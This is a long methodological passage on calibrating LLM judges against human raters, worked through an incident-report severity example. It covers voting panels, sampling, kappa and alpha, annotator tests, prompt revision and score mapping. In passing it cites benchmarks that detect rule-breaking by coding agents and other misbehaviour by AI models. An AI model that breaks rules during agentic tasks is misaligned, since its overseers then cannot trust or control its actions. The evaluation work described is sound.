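A majority vote lets through any error that two judges share. A veto lets through fewer unsupported scores but rejects many supported ones. If people read every rejected record and restore the supported scores, these wrong rejections add work but don't reduce accuracy. No voting rule catches an error that every judge makes, and in the study of feedback for programmers, most of the invalid feedback passed even under a veto rule.

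Escalating split records sends about 350 to a person if the judges' errors are independent and about 160 if they are shared. The number is smaller when errors are shared because the judges agree on more wrong verdicts. Split records are often the hard cases, so they are worth reading, but escalation misses the errors on which all the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they were unanimous. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when all eight answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong in 13% to 22% of cases on three benchmarks and in 79% on the hardest one.

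New evidence exposes some of these errors. *Unanimously Wrong* added retrieved counter-evidence to the prompt, which changed 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none. For incident reports, the separate search for contrary passages could supply the counter-evidence.

Some systems escalate to a stronger model when a cheap judge is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a judge's confidence to decide when to trust it, and guarantees a level of agreement with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested escalation from a cheap classifier called Jev to low-priced LLM judges. Escalation cut the cost of matching the best LLM judge by more than half on seven of nine datasets, but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Jev's confident mistakes never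 reached the second judge, which would have repeated most of them.

### What to measure before choosing

Results on other data are a poor basis for choosing a judge. Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic scorers that are cheaper than an LLM judge. One separated supported from unsupported claims well on a set of short answers but barely better than chance on a set of long ones. Choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets gave worse results on the fourth than always using the same scorer.

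A builder should therefore run two or three candidate judges, including a cheap one, on the same calibration set with the final prompt, and measure each one's sensitivity, specificity and cost per record. The unsupported labels in the calibration set should be real errors by the first model. With 100 unsupported labels, a measured specificity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between candidates could be due to chance.

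Before adding a second judge, the builder should look at the unsupported labels that the first judge approved and count how many the second also approves. In the example with shared errors, the second judge approves about 26 of the first judge's 40 wrong approvals, or 66%, but only 20% of all unsupported scores. If the judges' errors were independent, the two percentages would be equal.

The builder can then use half of the calibration set to choose the best single judge and the panel's voting rule, and compare that judge with the panel on the other half. If the panel doesn't clearly do better, the money for the extra calls is better spent on human labels.

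## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

Choosing a judge, testing it for bias and setting its threshold all require a calibration set with human labels. A mistake in those labels looks the same as a mistake by the judge, so the labelling deserves as much care as the judge's prompt.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

For the 2,000 incident reports, a team could proceed as follows:

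1. Draw 200 records at random from all 2,000, whatever the judge decided about them.
2. Train at least two raters on other records until they apply the codebook in the same way.
3. Give each rater the codebook and the quotations, and ask for every severity score that the quotations fit. Hide the first model's score and rationale and the judge's verdict.
4. Have a program mark a record as supported if the rater listed the first model's score and no other.
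5. Calculate how often the raters agree before they discuss anything, and keep both sets of labels.
6. Let the raters discuss the records on which they differ, and have a third person decide those they can't settle. Nobody sees the judge's verdicts until this is finished.

The raters have to see the quotations, which the first model chose, but they don't need its score. Hiding the score matters because people who start from a model's label tend to keep it, as the TREC comparison suggested. If the team also wants to check the model's scores, the raters can afterwards read each incident report in full and score it themselves.

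Training raters can be demanding. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot of 350 tasks and required raters to reach 80% accuracy before moving on to the real data. The labelling itself is manageable for 200 records. At three minutes per record, two raters who each label all 200 need 20 hours in total.

Suppose the raters produce these labels before their discussion:

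| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 150 | 12 |
| Rater A: unsupported | 8 | 30 |

The raters agree on 180 of the 200 records, or 90%. The team has to calculate this figure before the raters discuss their disagreements, because afterwards they will agree on everything. In the discussion, the raters label 10 of the 20 disputed records supported and 10 unsupported, which brings the totals to 160 supported and 40 unsupported.

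### What 86% agreement hides

The team can now compare the settled labels with the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Unsupported | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

```
percentage agreement = (152 + 20) / 200 = 86%
sensitivity          = 152 / 160        = 95%
specificity          = 20 / 40          = 50%
```

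The judge also approves 172 of the 200 records, so its approval rate is 86% too. That's a coincidence.

The judge agrees with the human labels on 86% of records, but a judge that approved every record would reach 80%, and this one approves half of the unsupported scores. Its error rates match those of the lenient judge in the first section, so the team can infer from the sample that it is probably in that scenario.

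The estimate of specificity is uncertain because the sample contains only 40 unsupported records. Its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%, while the interval for sensitivity runs from 90% to 97%. Halving the width of the specificity interval would take a sample of about 800 records.

Sampling rejected records more heavily, as a team might do because most of the unsupported scores seem to be there, distorts the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a team labelled 100 approved and 100 rejected records. At the rates in the table, it would find 88 supported and 12 unsupported records among the approvals, and 29 supported and 71 unsupported ones among the rejections. Sensitivity would then appear to be 75% and specificity 86%, although the judge hasn't changed. The team can correct this by giving each approved record a weight of 17.2 and each rejected one a weight of 2.8, the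 number of records each represents in the full collection, or avoid the problem by drawing a plain random sample.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of records that get the same label from both raters. It is easy to understand, but it counts agreement that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, used in several earlier comparisons, corrects for this. It suits two raters and unordered categories, such as supported and unsupported.

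```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

chance agreement = 0.80 x 0.86 + 0.20 x 0.14 = 0.716
kappa            = (0.86 - 0.716) / (1 - 0.716) = 0.51
```

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each approved its usual share of records but chose them at random. In the table, people call 80% of the records supported and the judge approves 86%, so by chance both would approve 68.8% of the records and both would reject 2.8%. The judge achieves about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, while a judge that approves everything achieves none and has a kappa of 0.

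Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percent agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, judges that matched the human choice about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap arises because the 85% figure excludes ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

A drawback of ordinary kappa for severity scores from 1 to 5 is that it counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as much as one between 1 and 5. Quadratically weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

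```
weighted kappa = 1 - (average squared gap) / (average squared gap by chance)
```

"By chance" again means that each rater's scores are paired at random with the other's. Suppose two people score 100 incidents, and the average squared gap expected by chance is 2. If they are one point apart on 20 incidents and agree on the rest, the average squared gap is 0.2 and weighted kappa is 0.90. If they are two points apart on those 20 incidents, the average squared gap is 0.8 and weighted kappa is 0.60. Percentage agreement is 80% in both cases.

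Krippendorff's alpha suits larger or messier projects because it can handle any number of raters, records that some raters skipped, and ordered or unordered categories.

```
alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)
```

Observed disagreement compares labels given to the same record, while expected disagreement compares labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of record or rater. For unordered categories, two labels either match or don't, but for ordered categories the formula can use the squared difference between labels. In the 200-record table, observed disagreement is 0.14 and expected disagreement is 0.283, so alpha is 0.51, almost identical to kappa.

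Researchers often describe these numbers in words. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" and one of 0.70 is "substantial", but *AdversaBench* (2026) calls kappas from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". A team can't tell from either word whether a judge that misses half of the unsupported scores is acceptable.

### When one class is rare

Kappa changes with how common each class is, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 95% and specificity at 50%, and only the share of supported scores varies.

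| Truly supported | Unsupported records in a sample of 200 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 73% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 40 | 86% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 10 | 93% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 2 | 95% | 0.14 |

As unsupported scores become rare, agreement rises and kappa falls. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, and it often appears in checks of LLM judges. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited texts had changed in the intended way. One said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98%, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was 0. Three experts in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) agreed 99.0% of the time on one question, but their mean kappa was 0.17.

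Agreement between a model judge and human annotators can vary with the kind of behavior being labeled. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) looked for several kinds of rule-breaking by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind, which involved reading files, but slightly below 0 on two others that hardly ever occurred.

Such low values reflect a real gap in the evidence, not just a quirk of the formula. The two raters in the moral judgment study never both labelled the same item "no", so their labels provide no evidence that they would recognise the same failures, though they may well be able to.

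Some researchers switch to statistics that stay high when one class dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports percentage agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is twice the percentage agreement minus 1. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one class becomes more common. On the 200 records, these give a much more flattering picture:

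| | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| A judge that approves everything | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

When errors are rare, a judge that catches none of them gets almost as high an AC1 score as one that catches half. Statistics like AC1 can be reasonable for comparing two careful people, but they are a poor choice for a judge meant to find those rare errors.

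Weighted kappa is also sensitive to bunched scores. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports ratings of legal summaries that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings were the same.

It is safest to publish the table of four counts, along with sensitivity, specificity and their intervals. Readers can calculate the other statistics from the counts. Sensitivity and specificity don't shift merely because one class is rarer, and a team needs them to correct its totals. If the sample contains only a handful of unsupported records, the team needs more of them before it can estimate specificity precisely.

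### Agreement between people as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.51 is hard to interpret until the team knows how well people agree on the same task. There is no independent record of whether a quotation supports a severity score, so the human labels serve as the standard. Those labels include mistakes and close calls, so even a very good judge can't match them perfectly.

The two raters had a kappa of 0.69 before their discussion. The judge's kappa with the settled labels was considerably lower, at 0.51, although its percentage agreement was close to theirs (86% against 90%). The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the settled labels should contain fewer mistakes than either rater's own. A fairer method is to calculate the judge's kappa with each rater separately and average the two.

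Agreement between people also shows how much of a judge's low agreement with them is due to the judge. In the moral judgment study, people and GPT-4.1-mini sorted answers by type of verdict. The average kappa between the people and the model was low, at 0.41, but it was only 0.59 between the people themselves. When people agree that weakly, improving the codebook may help more than replacing the judge.

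Reading individual disagreements often shows what to fix. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human checked 521 fields in bibliographic entries, such as the author or the year. They agreed on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. Many of the disagreements came from two fields. In one, the human treated the identifiers of a preprint and of the published paper as versions of the same work, while the judge treated them as a mismatch. Without those two fields, kappa was 0.84. The comparison helps locate the problem, but the 0.84 shouldn't replace the 0.67, since removing the fields with the most disagreement will always improve the result. The team should write the missing rule and measure agreement again on new records.

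### Judging like one more person

Two research groups have tried to use human labels to set a pass mark for models. Han and colleagues tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions, drawn from six collections. Three people had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the models did the same.

A model first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models did. But correlation ignores a constant bias. In the paper's hypothetical example, a judge that scores 0.3 points lower than people do has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

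The second step therefore used kappa. Han and colleagues averaged each model's kappa with the three people and compared this with the kappas between the people:

```
z = (model's average kappa - average kappa between people)
    / standard deviation of the kappas between people
```

Twenty-three models had a *z* between −1 and 1, which counted as human-like. Another four had a *z* above 1, meaning they agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other. These models may make fewer careless mistakes than people do, or they may miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

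GPT-4o passed the correlation test with 0.82, but in the second step its kappa of 0.73 was 1.55 standard deviations below the human average.

The pass mark is less reliable than it looks, because its standard deviation is calculated from only three values, one for each pair of the three people. The paper also reports an average kappa between people of 0.801, but its *z*-scores imply a value near 0.78, since Qwen3-30B has a kappa of 0.780 and a *z* of almost exactly 0. If the average really is 0.801, several of the models classed as human-like would probably fail. A team can treat the judge as one more rater without adopting this pass mark.

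### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a team would do at least as well with the model as with another person. Their test needs at least three raters, and 50 to 100 records are usually enough. It works like this:

1. Set aside one rater, say A.
2. For each record, check whether the judge's label or A's label agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.
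3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the judge.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose A agrees better with the others on 10 of 100 records, the judge agrees better on 5, and they tie on 85. The judge does at least as well as A on 90% of the records, and A does at least as well as the judge on 95%. The gap is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.039.

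```
t = (gap - ε) / standard error

ε = 0.2:  (0.05 - 0.2) / 0.039 = -3.9   the judge beats A
ε = 0.1:  (0.05 - 0.1) / 0.039 = -1.3   the judge does not beat A
```

The result therefore depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. This makes the test easiest to pass where human labels are most trustworthy. A team that worries more about errors than about cost should choose a smaller ε before seeing the results.

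Six models took the test on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

Skewed labels are a problem here too. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave that score would pass. Similarly, if only 5 of 100 incident-report scores were unsupported, a judge that approved everything could lose to a rater on at most 5 records, and would pass easily with an ε of 0.2. A check for leniency therefore needs the paper's remedy, which is to weight each record by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 5 unsupported records together then count as much as the 95 supported ones.

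The original test also requires the same people to label all the records, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of records with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by at most 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the alpha between people is 0.70, it may fall to 0.67.

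Eighteen models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One dataset had independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks the right models. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

They advise against using the test when alpha between human labelers is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, because replacing one noisy label with another makes little difference.

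### Whether agreement measures quality

All these methods assume that the people are broadly right. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues tested that assumption with a blind comparison in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026). Three trained coders and five models applied a codebook of 72 categories to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. A message could get several codes, so the researchers measured overlap as the number of codes two coders both assigned, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. Average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

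By the usual standard, the models did much worse than the people. But an education researcher who had not coded any of the messages compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their source. In the 515 human-model pairs where the researcher had a preference, they chose the human codes 265 times and the model's 250 times.

| Model | Average overlap with human coders | Share of decided comparisons won against human coders |
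|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 40% |

The near-even total depends on which models took part. Overlap was somewhat useful, since the three models with the most overlap did better in the blind comparison than the two with the least. But it couldn't show that the best models were about as good as the people.

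The results for individual codes suggest why. The human coders agreed fairly well on when to use the code for English language skills (an overlap of 0.48). When only one of the two sets of labels contained this code, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human coders'. The coders seem to have shared a narrow reading of the code, which three rounds of joint training may have reinforced. The expert favored the human coders on a code for support at different levels of difficulty, endorsing 86% of their uses and 27% of the models'.

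The study's main weakness is that one expert made all the judgments. That expert had not taken part in the coders' training and may have read the codebook differently, in which case the preferences don't show that the coders were wrong. The figures for single codes are also rough, because the median code had only 18 disputed pairs. The study does show that agreement with trained coders and the opinion of an independent expert can differ. A kappa of 0.51 is therefore ambiguous, because some of the judge's 28 "errors" in the running example may be the raters' errors.

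A team can check this with little effort by giving an outside expert the 28 disputed records, with the two verdicts in random order and their sources hidden. It should mix in some of the 172 records on which the judge and the raters agreed. If the expert reviews only the disputes, the judge's score can never fall, because every label the expert changes will then match the judge's verdict.

### When raters disagree for good reasons

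Step 6 of the procedure requires a single label for every record. This works when one rater overlooked a word, but less well when both readings are defensible. The raters' discussion should separate three kinds of dispute.

If raters disagree because one of them made a slip, the team corrects the label. If the codebook is unclear, the team adds a rule and relabels every record the rule affects. For example, raters might disagree about whether a bandage applied at the scene counts as medical treatment, and a sentence in the codebook can settle that. In the remaining cases, no rule would satisfy everyone. Experts may disagree about whether a panic attack after a crash is an injury, and a majority vote would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

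Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how such cases distort the choice of a judge. If a person and a judge each find "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to choose one, the person may usually choose "no" and the judge "yes". They would then disagree often, although they interpret the records in the same way. Another judge could match the person's forced answers better while understanding the records less well.

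Their remedy is to ask people and judges for every answer they consider reasonable. In an experiment where five commercial models rated the toxicity of comments, the judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The experiment covered only one, unusually subjective task, and checking a quotation against a codebook should leave less room for interpretation.

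In the running example, suppose the raters mark 10 of the 40 unsupported records as ones where either verdict is defensible, and the judge approved 6 of these and rejected 4. Specificity on the remaining records is 16 out of 30, or 53%, compared with 50% for all 40. The judge is lenient by either figure, so the team can act without resolving those 10 records. If the two figures were far apart, the team should report both.

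Sometimes the disagreement is between groups of labelers. Clinicians may read "lasting disability" more strictly than engineers do, and a judge whose labels match the larger group's can pass a test on the pooled labels while contradicting the smaller group's. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per record from each group. The team then has to either choose one group's reading for the codebook or publish separate results for each group.

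## Adjusting the judge to match human raters

The judge in the running example approves half of the unsupported scores, and the team can use the human labels to make it stricter. The team can rewrite the codebook or the judge's instructions, add examples, raise the score a record needs for approval, or fit a formula that estimates human scores from the judge's scores. The team should settle the prompt before setting a threshold or fitting a formula, because any change to the prompt shifts the scores that both rely on.

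### Splitting the 200 records

An adjusted judge usually does better on the records used to adjust it than on new ones. Some of the changes correct real misunderstandings, but others only happen to suit those records. Suppose a team tries six prompts on ten records, and each prompt has a 50% chance of getting any record right. A single prompt gets at least seven right 17% of the time. If the prompts' results were independent, the best of the six would do so 68% of the time, and the team would report an accuracy of 70% or more for a judge whose true accuracy is 50%. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the chance would be lower than 68%, but the best result would still overstate the judge's accuracy.

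A prompt revised to match one set of human ratings can match ratings of other texts less well. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* Their judges scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reported a set of facts. The researchers labelled 540 texts themselves and repeatedly revised the prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores came closer to their own. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on those texts but only 0.350 on 108 texts they had held back. Kimi K3 used the same prompt, which had not been tuned to its mistakes, and its kappa stayed at 0.71. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be due to chance, because the held-back set was small.

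The team in the running example could split its 200 records at random, before anyone reads the disagreements:

| Group | Records | Unsupported, roughly | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 60 | 12 | Read the disagreements, write rules, find examples |
| Selection | 40 | 8 | Choose between versions of the prompt |
| Test | 100 | 20 | Run the final judge once and report the result |

Once the prompt is final, the team can set the threshold on the first two groups together, leaving out any record used as an example in the prompt. If the team adds a rule to the codebook, the raters have to apply it to the test records too, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the team revises the judge again after a disappointing test result, it needs new test records.

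A test group of this size can only detect large improvements. If the adjusted judge rejects 15 of the 20 unsupported test records, its specificity is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%. Running the old judge on the same records and comparing the verdicts one by one shows somewhat more clearly whether the adjustment helped.

### Reading the disagreements and rewriting the codebook

The revision group should contain about eight disagreements. For each one, the team looks for the words in the codebook that the judge and the raters applied differently. For example, the judge may have counted a night in hospital for observation as medical treatment. A new rule is useful if it covers every case of that kind, as "Observation is not treatment" does. A rule about warehouse workers kept overnight would fit one record and help little with the other 1,999.

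*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes this process for a judge that compared two possible moves by an AI facilitator in a group conversation. With the first rubric, the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.29. The researchers read the cases and found that the annotators considered the state of the conversation before comparing the moves, so they rewrote the rubric in two stages. Kappa rose to 0.70 on 50 decision points. The same points seem to have guided the revision, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

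Eight disagreements may be too few to show a pattern. The team can add records to the revision group without drawing them at random, because it doesn't estimate any error rates from that group. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, found useful cases by looking for disagreement between models. Six models applied an early codebook with 30 categories to 6,595 utterances by tutors, and the researchers compared several ways of using the utterances with strong disagreement to improve the codebook. The six models then labelled 4,032 other utterances with each version of the codebook.

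| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy against the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | None | 53.4% |
| A model rewrites it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts check the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts label contested cases and explain why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revise it themselves | Six months of weekly work | 57.8% |

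The third and fourth rows show the best of several variants. For the fifth row, two experts labelled 120 contested utterances without seeing the models' answers, and a model turned the experts' explanations into rules.

That method had an advantage in the comparison because it came last, after the experts had practiced with the other two, and because their labels happened to cover 24 of the categories. The experts' own codebook had a disadvantage because they made the test labels while still revising it and didn't update the earlier labels. Still, a gain of 11.5 points from less than three hours of each expert's time is large, and the model achieved nothing without their input.

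Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, also tried to do without human labels. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another (alpha rose by 0.069), but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. People have to decide which side of a boundary a case belongs on, even though a model can word the rule well.

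Clearer rules can also help the raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that clarifying an underspecified codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and the more capable models.

### Adding borderline examples

Some boundaries are easier to show than to define. The most useful examples are pairs that differ only in the fact that decides the verdict:

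| Given severity | Quotation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Surgeons warned him that he might never walk unaided again." | unsupported |
| 4 | "Two years later he cannot walk unaided, and surgeons say the damage is permanent." | supported |

A few well-chosen human labels can be enough to bring a judge closer to human raters. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a model wrote programs that graded how relevant a passage was to a search topic. Giving the model 16 human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by 0.096 to 0.166 on Krippendorff's alpha. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labels for the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest changed alpha by at most 0.031. The 16 labels also removed most of the programs' bias towards high grades, and LLM judges improved when given the same labels.

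The evidence for putting examples in a judge's prompt is mixed. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew examples from 20 labelled items and tested the judge on ten others, where its alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The procedure is right, but ten items are too few to rule out luck. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using a small number of labels and found that adding examples to the prompt did poorly. A team should keep its examples only if they improve the results on the selection group.

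### The AI Incident Tracker pilot

In its June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative revised a prompt by comparing results, changing the prompt and comparing again. The pilot tested models that classify incidents and did not use a judge, but the same loop works for a judge.

The team chose ten incidents, one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two experts with backgrounds in AI research classified them independently under five taxonomies, using the same instructions as the models. The experts then settled their disagreements, and the team compared eight models' labels with the agreed ones.

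| Taxonomy | What it records | Ratings | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious each of ten kinds of harm was | 100 | Several matched or beat the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | The regulatory risk tier | 10 | Four of eight did worse than chance |
| Causal | When in the AI's lifecycle the harm arose, and whether anyone intended it | 30 | All beat the human baseline |
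| Domain | One of seven kinds of risk | 10 | Most were close to the human baseline |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower kinds | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

The human baseline was the agreement between the two experts before their discussion. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the EU AI Act risk level. For risk level, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative kappas with the agreed labels.

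Claude Opus 4.6 then read the reasoning behind every model's risk-level ratings, especially the ratings that differed from the experts' labels. It proposed five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each one separately and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt had the best overall results and matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same rating on repeated runs 94% of the time.

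The pilot demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence of improvement. With only ten incidents, one changed label moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. The team also chose the best model and the best of several prompts on the same ten incidents that had supplied the errors. The team acknowledges both problems in its report, treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

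Opus 4.6 went from slightly below the human baseline on subdomains to at or above it, even though the clarifications dealt only with the EU AI Act, which suggests that luck could easily have affected the results.

The human baseline for severity is also low. Two experts reached a kappa of only 0.31, so a model can match them without being very reliable.

### Moving the approval threshold

If the judge returns a probability that a score is supported, the team can make it stricter without touching the prompt. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 scores are supported and the labelled records give these invented error rates:

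| Approve at or above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Records rejected | Unsupported among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% | 280 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 70% | 440 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 85% | 740 | 340 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 gives people 160 more records to read, and half of them are unsupported. Raising it again to 0.9 adds another 300, of which only 60 are unsupported. The right threshold depends on how much reading the team can do and how much harm an unsupported score would cause.

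A threshold that works for one judge may not work for another. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge setups with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A 7 on the nine-point scale meant a response was usable without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of the responses a 7 or higher, while the share among the judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A judge's strictness had little to do with how well it ranked the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 and one fine-tuned model ranked them about equally well, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

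Fitting a threshold on very few labels can make it worse. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested the cheap classifier Jev on benchmarks for detecting misbehaviour by AI models. Fitting the threshold on ten labels raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793 overall, but lowered F1 by 0.025 on the benchmarks with validated labels.

A team can also choose a threshold that limits a particular kind of error. Goo and colleagues' method, described earlier, limits the share of unsupported records that the judge misses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web for more evidence, and if it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person.

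### Mapping the judge's scores to human scores

A threshold adjusts one boundary, while a mapping can adjust a whole scale. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested one on student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. It has two steps:

1. A regression predicts the human score from the judge's output. It uses a penalty that keeps the formula from following every quirk of a small sample.
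2. The program matches ranks. If the lowest 20% of the predictions lie below 2.4, and people gave 20% of the labelled essays a 1, every new prediction below 2.4 becomes a 1.

GPT-4o-mini's raw scores had a weighted kappa of 0.458 with the human scores. After the researchers fitted the mapping on 50 labelled essays, kappa on 7,421 other essays rose to 0.541. Using 200 labels brought no further gain, presumably because the mapping mainly corrects how strict the judge is. It can't do much when the judge gives the worse essay a higher score.

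The full method, RULERS, also improves the judge's output before the mapping. A model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items. The judge marks each item absent, partly present or clearly present, and supplies quotations as evidence. Kappa reached 0.693 with 50 labels and 0.708 with 200 when the mapping was fitted to those answers. On a set of summaries, however, RULERS did worse than the plain judge with a mapping when both had 50 or 100 labels, and only slightly better with 150 or 200. The judges were older models, and newer ones may need less correction.

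For yes-or-no verdicts, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues reduces to a formula with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which a program fits to the human labels:

```
log-odds(people say "supported") = a + b x log-odds(judge says "supported")

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 - p))
```

If *a* is −1.5 and *b* is 1, a judge's probability of 90% becomes 67%, and the judge's probability has to be at least 82% before people are more likely than not to agree. For longer scales, the method also fits a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring points. The researchers tried it on six judges with 20 to 320 labels, and on average it gave more accurate scores and better probabilities than the judges did on their own.

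The 100 records in the revision and selection groups are enough to fit a simple formula like this, but not a much more flexible one. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a straight-line correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. The straight-line correction was the better choice with 100 labels, and the network was better with 1,500.

The mapping should also target the figure that the team plans to report. When Lyu and Thompson corrected the judges' average scores and then counted the responses at 7 or above, the share was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly fitting the probability that a response scores 7 or above cut the error to at most 0.1 points. But giving every response the same probability, without using a judge, worked about as well for the overall share. An accurate share doesn't show that the judge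 is useful, so the team should also check on the test records that supported scores tend to get higher probabilities than unsupported ones.

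## Correcting totals for the judge's errors

The human labels that measure the judge's errors can also correct its total. The calculations below use the unadjusted judge, so all 200 labelled records can serve as the calibration set. For an adjusted judge, only the test records could be used.

### Why the approved share is biased

The regression for lenient judges started from this equation, which also shows why the approved share is biased:

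```
share approved = true share x sensitivity
               + (1 - true share) x (1 - specificity)
```

In the running example, sensitivity is 95% and specificity 50%. If 80% of the severity scores are supported, the judge approves 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the collection correctly and 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% wrongly, which adds up to the 86% it reported. The bias is the share wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected:

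```
bias = (1 - true share) x (1 - specificity) - true share x (1 - sensitivity)
     = 0.20 x 0.50 - 0.80 x 0.05
     = 0.06
```

The bias depends on the true share, even if the judge never changes:

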